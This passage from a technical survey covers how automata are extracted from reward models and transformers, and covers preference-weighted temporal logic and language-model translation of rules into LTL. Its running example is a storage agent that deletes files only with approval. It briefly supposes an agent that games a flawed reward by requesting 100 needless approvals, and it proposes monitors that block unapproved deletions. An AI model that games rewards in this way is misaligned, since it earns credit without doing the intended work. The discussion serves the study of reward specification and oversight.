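Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a similar fault in real networks. They trained small transformers only on acceptable sequences. Several of their languages have a "garbage state" that, like "rule broken", a sequence can never leave. The transformers never saw a sequence enter this state, and they didn't learn it. On a language that allows only 1s, their accuracy on long test sequences was 0%, yet the extracted automata agreed with them 100% of the time, so the extraction had correctly captured the wrong language the networks had learned.

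### Agreement with the network, and with people

An extracted automaton can also be right when the network is wrong. Suppose a reward model stores an approval as a number h, which is 1 after an approval and 0 after a deletion. Each o multiplies h by 0.99, and the model penalises any deletion made when h is below 0.5, so an approval expires after 69 o's.

An exact automaton for this model needs 71 states, 69 of them to count down. Omlin and Giles's method would give only three states for any q up to 100. The first o lowers h from 1 to 0.99, which is still in the same box, so no number of o's changes the approval in the automaton. The automaton exactly matches the rule the company wants, but not the one the reward model computes. The equivalence check of Weiss and colleagues can miss this fault too, because it explores from only one hidden state in each region.

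Adriaensen and Maene report a real case of this kind. Their transformers were supposed to recognise parity but made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average. In two of three runs, the program still extracted the correct automaton for parity. On the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings, the extracted automata matched the transformers only about half the time.

The right trade-off between fidelity and size depends on what the automaton is for. If the designer plans to train the agent on the automaton instead of the network, a small one may be better, since it can remove the network's instability. But if the agent will keep learning from the network, the automaton needs to be faithful enough to show the designer the network's faults, including an approval that expires after 69 steps.

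A designer can measure the automaton's fidelity by comparing its outputs with the network's on a few hundred random sequences. The test should include sequences as long as the agent's real runs, and the designer should repeat it as the agent's behaviour changes.

Even if the automaton matches the network perfectly, that doesn't show that it captures what people want. People's wishes shape their comparisons, the network learns from those comparisons, and a program extracts the automaton from the network. Checking the automaton against the network tests only the last step. Testing the earlier steps requires showing people sequences such as "a, d, d".

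### Rewards instead of verdicts

A cutoff like −1.5 works for a rule with a single penalty, but reward models often give many different scores. Two histories that should count as the same state will rarely get exactly the same score, so plain L* would create a new state for almost every sequence.

In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) treat two numbers as equal if they differ by at most a tolerance t. They designed the method for language models, which give a probability for each possible next symbol, but it applies to any deterministic automaton with numbers on its transitions.

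The tolerance can still separate histories that a person would probably treat alike. Suppose t is 0.1, and a reward model gives 0.91, 0.97 and 1.04 for an approved deletion after three different histories. The first two numbers count as equal, and so do the last two, but 0.91 and 1.04 don't. The program therefore forms groups in which every pair is within t, then splits them until each event leads from any given group to only one group. As a result, at least one of the three histories ends up in a different state from the other two.

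The program compares the probabilities of single symbols, because the probability of a whole sequence shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. The equivalent for a reward model is to compare the rewards for single steps instead of total rewards.

Weiss and colleagues tested their extraction program on networks trained on three small automata, with 9, 5 and 4 states, that have to remember events from arbitrarily long ago. The program recovered the exact structure of all three in 15 to 73 seconds. It did much worse on data from a sequence-prediction competition, where it reached about its limit of 5,000 states on seven of ten data sets. On one of these, the automaton's most likely next symbol differed from the network's 59% of the time, compared with 29% for a simple table based on the last four symbols.

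The tolerance strongly affects the size of the automaton. On another data set, a tolerance of 0.1 produced a one-state automaton whose predictions differed from the network's 38% of the time. Halving the tolerance and keeping rare sequences produced 152 states and reduced this figure to 9%.

With a tolerance of 0.1 per step, the extracted automaton's total reward over 100 steps can be off by 10. A difference of 0.1 between two runs would matter little, since under the Bradley–Terry model people would choose the better run only 52.5% of the time. Suppose the reward model gives 0.05 for every unnecessary approval and 1 for an approved deletion. The automaton can omit the 0.05 and stay within the tolerance, but an agent that asks for 100 unnecessary approvals collects as much reward as it would for five approved deletions.

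### Transformers

A transformer has no hidden state that it updates after each event, so the program must divide something else into regions. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) train a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, including its internal summary of each sequence. They then apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network.

Zhang and colleagues tested this extraction method on 16 formal languages. For the 11 that the transformer had learned, the extracted automata agreed with it at least 95% of the time. On four of the other five, agreement was between 69% and 76%, and the extracted automata could have around 30 states, although the languages typically need fewer than ten. The researchers take these large automata as a sign that the transformer had memorised sequences instead of learning the rule. On the fifth language, parity,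 the automaton agreed with the transformer 99.6% of the time, although the transformer was right only half the time.

Adriaensen and Maene consider the extra network unnecessary and use the transformer's activations just before its output layer as the hidden state. The transformer computes these activations from the whole sequence each time, but the extraction program only requires the region a sequence ends in. When they trained transformers on both acceptable and unacceptable sequences, the program recovered the right automaton in 17 of 18 runs on the six languages that these transformers could learn.

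Preference Transformer, the reward model of Kim and colleagues, would still be awkward to convert because its input is only a fixed window of recent steps. With a window of 100 steps, an exact automaton for the deletion rule would need about 100 states to track when an approval leaves the window.

### Raw inputs without labels

All these methods need a finite list of possible events, but a reward model's inputs may be images, positions or the text of emails. A designer who has a labelling function can choose an example of each event and build test sequences from those examples. The extracted automaton depends on which examples the designer chose. If a reward model relies on the time of day instead of the owner's approval, and every test step takes place at noon, the automaton can't reveal that reliance. The designer can check for such problems by building several raw versions of each labelled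 sequence and testing whether the model classifies them all the same way.

Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, do not use a labelling function. Their program takes recorded runs with a reward at each step and looks for conflicts, where the same state, action and next state earned different rewards. In the deletion example, deleting the same file might earn +1 in one run and −10 in another.

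The program resolves these conflicts by assigning a machine state to the beginning and end of every step. The same step from the same machine state must always lead to the same next machine state and earn the same reward. An integer programming solver looks for an assignment in which the fewest kinds of step change the machine state. These steps are the "hidden triggers", and in this example they would include the owner's approval. The search starts with two machine states and adds another whenever no solution exists.

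An agent using this method learned to act optimally on each of four office errands. The solver needed only 4 to 44 recorded runs, but its total running time rose from 0.1 seconds on the easiest task to 12,000 seconds on the hardest. It was much faster when the agent received rewards along the way. A simulated breakfast task took 4 seconds to solve with a reward at each stage, and 1,103 seconds when the whole reward came at the end. A harder version took 154 seconds with rewards at each stage, and without them the solver found no stable solution in 100,000 seconds. This favors extraction from a reward model, since many reward models score every step, while a person comparing runs judges each one only as a whole.

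The method would still need changes, because it requires discrete states and actions and treats any difference in reward as a conflict, so a designer would have to round a neural network's scores first. The experiments also covered only machines that never return to a state they have left, a restriction added to save time. Under that restriction, a run with ten approved deletions could need 21 machine states, because each new approval and each deletion would lead to a new state. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) is more recent work on learning reward machines without labels.

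### Building the automaton into the network

If the network is already an automaton when training ends, nobody has to extract one. Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, begin with a probabilistic automaton. A vector h contains the probability of being in each state, and each event x has a matrix T[x] with the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The update is

h_t = h_{t−1} T[x_t].

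The matrices come from adjustable parameters through a softmax with a temperature τ. Suppose the parameters for two possible next states are 2 and 0. At τ = 1, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. At τ = 0.2, the first probability rises to 99.995%. Training starts at τ = 1 so that the network can learn gradually, then lowers the temperature until each event leads to one next state almost with certainty. The program then reads the automaton from the matrices and merges states that behave identically. The designer only has to choose the maximum number of states.

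Umili and Capobianco report that DeepDFA beat an exact solver when the target automaton had more than 20 states or the training data contained mislabelled examples. It was also more accurate than the extraction method of Weiss and colleagues, and its automata were closer to the right size. DeepDFA learned from sequences labelled as accepted or rejected, but a designer could in principle train the same kind of network on preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. The automaton would then match the network, but it could still differ from what people want. For example, if the training runs never contained two deletions, DeepDFA could also learn that an approval lasts forever.

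*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) also learns the labelling function. A network converts each raw state into probabilities over a set of symbols, and a probabilistic automaton reads those symbols and predicts the reward. Both parts train together on the rewards the agent observes.

The researchers tested this on navigation tasks in which the state was either a position or a 64 by 64 pixel image. The agents generally earned more reward than agents with an ordinary recurrent network, especially when the task included items to avoid. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5 made little difference. But the researchers gave the model the correct number of symbols, which a designer usually wouldn't know. The agents' rewards also don't show whether the learned automata were right. And the symbols have no names, so someone would have to work out whether "symbol 3"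 means that the owner approved a deletion or just that the owner was online.

### Reward trees

A designer can also get a readable reward model by giving up memory. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) learn a decision tree directly from comparisons. The tree applies a series of tests to a single step, such as whether some measurement is above a threshold, and each leaf gives a reward.

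The algorithm first uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a return for each run, then spreads that return evenly over the run's steps. The reward for a leaf of the tree is the average over all the steps that reach it. The algorithm adds the questions to the tree that most reduce the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, then removes those that contribute little. On three aircraft-handling tasks, trees with about 20 leaves were broadly competitive with neural networks.

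A tree like this can't learn the deletion rule from single events. Suppose the estimated return is 0 for "a, d" (an approval, then a deletion) and −3 for "d, a". Each step then has a reward of 0 in the first run and −1.5 in the second. The leaf for approvals contains one step from each run, so its reward is the average, −0.75. The leaf for deletions has the same reward, so both runs total −1.5.

If each step also records whether there was a live approval beforehand, the tree can give approved and unapproved deletions separate leaves, with rewards of 0 and −1.5. The totals become −0.75 for "a, d" and −2.25 for "d, a", which ranks them correctly. But the tree can't learn to keep that record, so someone has to write the update rule.

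## Using written rules and learned preferences together

REMAP learns an automaton from comparisons, and extraction recovers one from a trained reward model. In both cases, comparisons are the only source of information about the goal. A designer who can already write down part of the goal can use the two kinds of information together. Researchers have divided the work in three main ways:

- A written rule fixes which behaviour is allowed, and comparisons choose among the allowed behaviours.
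- An automaton produces the comparisons, and a reward model learns from them.
- A language model drafts the formula or automaton, and data or people correct it.

### A fixed formula with learned weights

Weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL) multiplies the robustness score of each part of a formula by a positive weight before combining the parts:

score(φ ∧ ψ) = min(w₁ · score(φ), w₂ · score(ψ))

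score(φ ∨ ψ) = max(w₁ · score(φ), w₂ · score(ψ))

"Always" works like "and" across time steps, and "eventually" works like "or", with one weight for each step. The designer writes the formula, and people's comparisons determine the weights.

Changing the weights never changes which runs satisfy the formula, meaning those with a positive score. Multiplying a score by a positive number keeps its sign. A minimum is positive exactly when all its inputs are positive, and a maximum is positive exactly when at least one is, so weighting the inputs doesn't change the sign of either. This holds at every level of the formula. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) points out that no choice of weights can make a run that breaks the rules score higher than one that keeps them.

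Suppose the storage agent must keep the approval rule, and must also delete a file of at least 1 gigabyte that nobody has opened for at least 3 months. Here are three runs that each delete one file:

| File deleted | Approved? | Size margin | Age margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 9 GB, unopened for 5 months | Yes | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| B: 4 GB, unopened for 15 months | Yes | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
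| C: 50 GB, unopened for 30 months | No | 49 | 27 | −∞ | −∞ |

If a manager prefers the run that deletes A to the run that deletes B, the weight on age must be more than 1.5 times the weight on size. When requirements are joined by "and", a larger weight makes a requirement matter less, because only the lowest product counts. No weights can make C the best choice.

The approval rule has no natural margin, so it scores +∞ while the agent keeps it and −∞ once the agent breaks it. This follows Karagulle and colleagues' workaround for the condition "speed equals zero". The best margin for that condition is 0, so without the workaround every car that stopped properly would score 0 and no weights could rank one above another.

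### Driving and racing

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method on two simulated driving scenarios, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. In each scenario, eight people compared 50 pairs of trajectories, all of which obeyed the traffic rules. The learner tried 1,000 random sets of weights for each person and kept the best. The researchers compared it with a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. They also tested one participant's models on pairs in which one car obeyed the stop-sign rule and the other broke it:

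| | WSTL | Bradley–Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted preferences, stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Predicted preferences, pedestrian | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Preferred the lawful car, after training on lawful pairs only | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Preferred the lawful car, after training on mixed pairs too | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The WSTL scores of 100% follow from the proof. The more useful finding is that the guarantee didn't make the method worse at predicting what people liked. The other two models received the ordinary robustness score as an input, which was enough information to rank lawful driving above unlawful driving, but comparisons between lawful cars didn't train them to use it that way.

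Random search can miss the best weights, but an exact search is hard because weights at different levels of the formula multiply each other. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) first removes every part of the formula whose score has the opposite sign to the whole, since such parts can't affect the result. It then takes logarithms, which turn the products into sums. A standard solver for mixed-integer linear programs can then search for the weights that put the most pairs in the right order.

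In a robot navigation task with five comparisons, reversing one answer changed the robot's route. The researchers present this as responsiveness to small changes in preference. It also means one mistaken answer can change what the robot does.

They then used the method to predict the finishing order of Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula covered laps completed, starting position, the gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The solver fitted the weights to the races of 2021, 2022 and 2024, and the researchers tested them on the 2025 race. These are the shares of pairs of cars in the right order:

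| Formula | Cars that didn't start or finish | Training races | 2025 race | 2025 race, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Left out | 92.9% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| Full | Included | 85.3% | 85.3% | 78.8% |
| Without lap times | Left out | 93.9% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| Without lap times | Included | 90.2% | 64.7% | 78.9% |

The solver fitted the training races better than random search in all four cases, but predicted the 2025 race better in only one. It clearly overfitted in the last row. One test race is little evidence, but a better search evidently doesn't make up for a formula that leaves out something important. Karagulle and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that an expert has to write the formula.

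### Which rankings the weights can produce

Even with ideal weights, a formula may be unable to match a person's preferences. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, give an example with two requirements, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, and four runs with these margins:

| Run | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

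Four runs have 24 possible rankings, but the formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" can produce only 7 of them. For example, it can't rank both extremes, runs 1 and 4, above run 2, because run 1 ranks above run 2 only if the weight on y is more than 16 times the weight on x, and run 4 does so only if the weight on x is more than 4 times the weight on y.

Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings possible. "φ or φ" is logically equivalent to φ, but the two copies can have different weights, so one can favour run 1 while the other favours run 4. Joining the copies with "and" doesn't help here, but it does for the formula "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", where "or" doesn't. The researchers have no general rule for which repetitions work.

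The researchers also developed a test that can show whether a formula meets a condition guaranteeing that it can rank a given set of runs in every order. The formula didn't meet this condition for 12 similar trajectories in a robot navigation task. This doesn't prove that some ranking is impossible, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They also showed that the same formula can rank some set of 45 runs in every order, although a real robot might not be able to follow all 45.

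Two formulas that allow the same behaviour can differ in how well they fit people's preferences. A designer who shortens a rule may reduce the range of preferences its weights can represent.

### Deciding which approved deletions are worth making

WSTL has a more basic problem when the storage agent deletes many files. If the formula is satisfied when some deletion *eventually* meets the size and age requirements, only the best deletion affects the score, and the agent gains nothing from a second useful one. If every deletion must *always* meet them, only the worst one affects the score, and an agent that deletes nothing gets the highest possible score.

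For this task, it seems better to separate the rule from the score completely. A monitor runs the three-state approval automaton and blocks any deletion without a live approval. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model learns the value of each approved deletion from the file's size, age and type, and adds up these values. It can also learn a small penalty for each request.

The reward model doesn't need to track history for the approval rule, because the monitor already does. The comparisons should also be more informative, since a rater who rejects a run that breaks the rule tells us little about which files are worth deleting.

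If the monitor checks every deletion and the labels are right, errors in the reward model can't make the agent delete a file without approval, though they can still make it delete the wrong approved files.

Comparisons don't correct the rule itself in this way. Suppose managers repeatedly prefer runs in which the agent deletes obvious duplicates without asking. A WSTL learner can't fit those answers, so it treats them as unavoidable errors and fits as many of the others as it can. A monitor prevents such runs from happening. The designer should therefore include some simulated violations among the comparisons and count how often people prefer them. If they often do, the rule probably needs an exception.

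### Comparisons produced by an automaton

*RLAF*, by Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, starts from a complete automaton for the task and uses it in place of a human reviewer. A program scores each trajectory as

score = w_s · N − w_d · D,

where N is the number of subgoals that the agent completed in the right order and D is its distance from the next one. The weight w_s is much larger than w_d, so distance mainly separates trajectories with equal progress. Suppose the agent must fetch a key and then open a chest, with w_s = 100 and w_d = 1. A run that gets the key and ends 2 squares from the chest scores 98. One that gets the key and ends 7 squares away scores 93, and one that ends next to the key without taking it scores −1.

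The program uses these scores only to decide which trajectory in a pair is better. A reward model then learns from the pairs by minimising

L = Σ max(0, m − (R̂(better) − R̂(worse))),

where R̂ is the discounted sum of learned rewards. A pair stops affecting training once the better trajectory leads by the margin m. The reward model takes the automaton's state as an input, so it doesn't have to learn any memory.

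In the static version, the program collects trajectories from a random policy, trains the reward model once and then trains the agent. In the dynamic version, it repeats this cycle with trajectories from the latest policy, which suits tasks where a random policy rarely gets past the first subgoal.

The researchers compared both versions with a reward machine, a method that rewards progress on an LTL formula, and other hand-designed rewards. In two of four grid tasks, the dynamic version eventually earned the most reward per step of training. In the other two, both versions were competitive and often did better than the alternatives. Both versions also outperformed the alternatives on a mountain-car task and a simulated warehouse with a 12-dimensional state.

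*RLAF* also has a convergence theorem for finite environments. It guarantees a policy within ε_r + ε_t of the best one, with high probability, under four assumptions:

- Whenever the automaton prefers one trajectory, its true return is higher by at least some fixed amount.
- The reward model can represent the right ordering.
- For most trajectories, the learned return is within ε_r of the true return.
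- The agent keeps trying every action in every combined state of environment and automaton.

The theorem depends mostly on the third assumption, which comparisons can't establish. Doubling every true return would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so they can't determine the size of the returns. The remaining term, ε_t, covers errors on unusual trajectories, and the theorem does not bound it.

### Why learn a reward that could be written down?

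A designer who has the automaton could attach rewards directly to its transitions, but these numbers can be awkward to get right. *RLAF* avoids the need to choose them. The designer still has to choose w_s, w_d, a distance measure and the margin m, but the weights don't have to be exact because only the ranking matters. In the key example, raising w_s from 100 to 1,000 would leave the order of the three runs unchanged.

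The experiments don't show that learning from comparisons caused the better results. The reward machine gave a reward of +1 for each step of progress through the automaton and −0.1 per action, so its rewards didn't depend on the distance to the next subgoal. *RLAF*'s comparisons contained that information. A fairer test would add a distance-based reward to the reward machine.

The same question arises with *RLAF*'s second scoring method, which trains a "teacher" agent in a simpler environment and records how valuable each automaton transition was. Agents in larger grids learned faster with these values. But the agents could also use the values directly in planning, without any comparisons.

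This approach would add little for the deletion rule. The rule has no subgoals, so a program could rank runs only by whether they follow it. The reward model would then learn a penalty for deleting in the state "no live approval", but a designer can write that penalty in one line. The size of the learned penalty would depend largely on m, which the designer also chose.

Rule-generated comparisons look more useful when added to human ones. In the driving study, adding 50 pairs of lawful and unlawful trajectories raised the Bradley–Terry model's preference for lawful cars from 40% to 87%. A program could similarly add thousands of pairs that people would rarely see, such as "a, d, o" over "a, d, d". Such training doesn't replace a monitor, since the preference for lawful cars still reached only 87%.

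### How well language models translate rules

All of these methods need somebody to write the rule. A language model can draft it from a plain sentence, and the draft will usually be valid LTL, but it may not have the right meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of valid formulas from a small model, Mistral-7B, from 10.0% to 92.8% by restricting its output to correct syntax and showing it relevant examples, but only 38.5% of the formulas had the right meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system built for this kind of translation, produced valid syntax 93.7% of the time and the right meaning 27.8% of the time on sentences about specific settings.

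Larger models do better. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested five models on 5,900 sentences, using a program to check whether each translation was logically equivalent to the intended formula:

| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
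| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Accuracy fell as formulas got longer, their temporal operators became more deeply nested and their automata got larger. The length of the English sentence mattered much less. When the sentences described a robot moving between coloured regions instead of abstract propositions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 48.4% right.

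These formulas were randomly generated, and many are stranger than anything a company would write. Some of the sentences were also wrong, and the researchers had to rewrite 29% of the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about 10 percentage points. But simple templates don't guarantee high accuracy either. Reported accuracies on VLTL, a 2025 benchmark with only 43 templates, are around 95 to 100%, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69% on its requirements without examples and 76% with them.

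Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, used 15 sentences from real software requirements. Six models translated each sentence five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 did best, with 83% correct, and GPT 5-mini did worst, with 63%. (Newer models than those in either study may do better.)

The hardest sentence to translate, which resembles the deletion rule, permits a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of its translations were correct. Models typically wrote that an override is permitted if neither condition holds. This formula never forbids anything, because it leaves open what happens when one of the conditions does hold.

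The same mistake would turn "the agent may delete a file if it has a live approval" into

G(Y(¬d S a) → d)

instead of G(d → Y(¬d S a)). The reversed formula requires a deletion immediately after every approval and allows deletions without one. It accepts "d, d, d" and rejects "a, o".

### Correcting the draft

Environment rewards can correct some drafts. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, combined a language model with reward-machine learning in an algorithm called LARL-RM:

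1. GPT-3.5-Turbo describes how to do the task, matches each step to a list of known events and drafts an automaton.
2. A logic solver finds the smallest reward machine that fits the rewards seen so far and is compatible with the draft. Compatible means that the draft accepts every sequence that ends with a positive reward.
3. The agent learns with this reward machine until it sees rewards that the machine didn't predict. The solver then builds a new machine.
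4. If the draft rejected a sequence that earned a positive reward, the program adds that sequence to the prompt and requests a new draft.

The program limits the number of drafts and can ignore them all if they keep failing. The researchers could therefore prove that, with long enough episodes, the agent eventually learns an optimal policy even if the language model gives the worst possible answers. With 16 environment states, a three-state reward machine and three-state drafts, the theorem requires episodes of 384 steps.

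In two simulated traffic tasks, the drafts made learning about 30% faster. An incompatible draft could slow learning down if the program never requested a replacement. Both tasks were small, and the results are averages of only five runs.

Suppose an approved deletion earns +1. A draft that requires two approvals for each deletion fails the compatibility check as soon as "a, d" earns a reward. A draft in which one approval lasts forever passes, because it accepts every sequence that should earn a reward, along with many that shouldn't. The solver can still learn the right reward machine, but only after the agent makes an unapproved deletion and receives the penalty. LARL-RM also needs an environment that already gives the right rewards. If a company has no such rewards, people have to correct the draft.

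Bayat and colleagues use a program with fixed grammatical rules to translate the formula back into English, and ask the user to confirm the translation before the system builds a controller. In a literal translation of the reversed deletion formula, the user would at least read that every approval leads to an immediate deletion. The researchers haven't yet measured how many errors users catch this way, and people in earlier studies often approved faulty specifications even when they read them in English.

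People have an easier question to answer when they can compare several drafts. GPT 5.2 produced at least one correct formula in five attempts for 93% of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements. A program can compare the drafts as automata, so the manager only has to judge sequences that some drafts accept and others reject.

This fails when all the drafts contain the same mistake. Four of the six models never produced a correct formula for the override requirement in five attempts. A designer should also run each draft on a few sequences whose verdicts are already known. For the deletion rule, a single unapproved "d" exposes the reversed formula.
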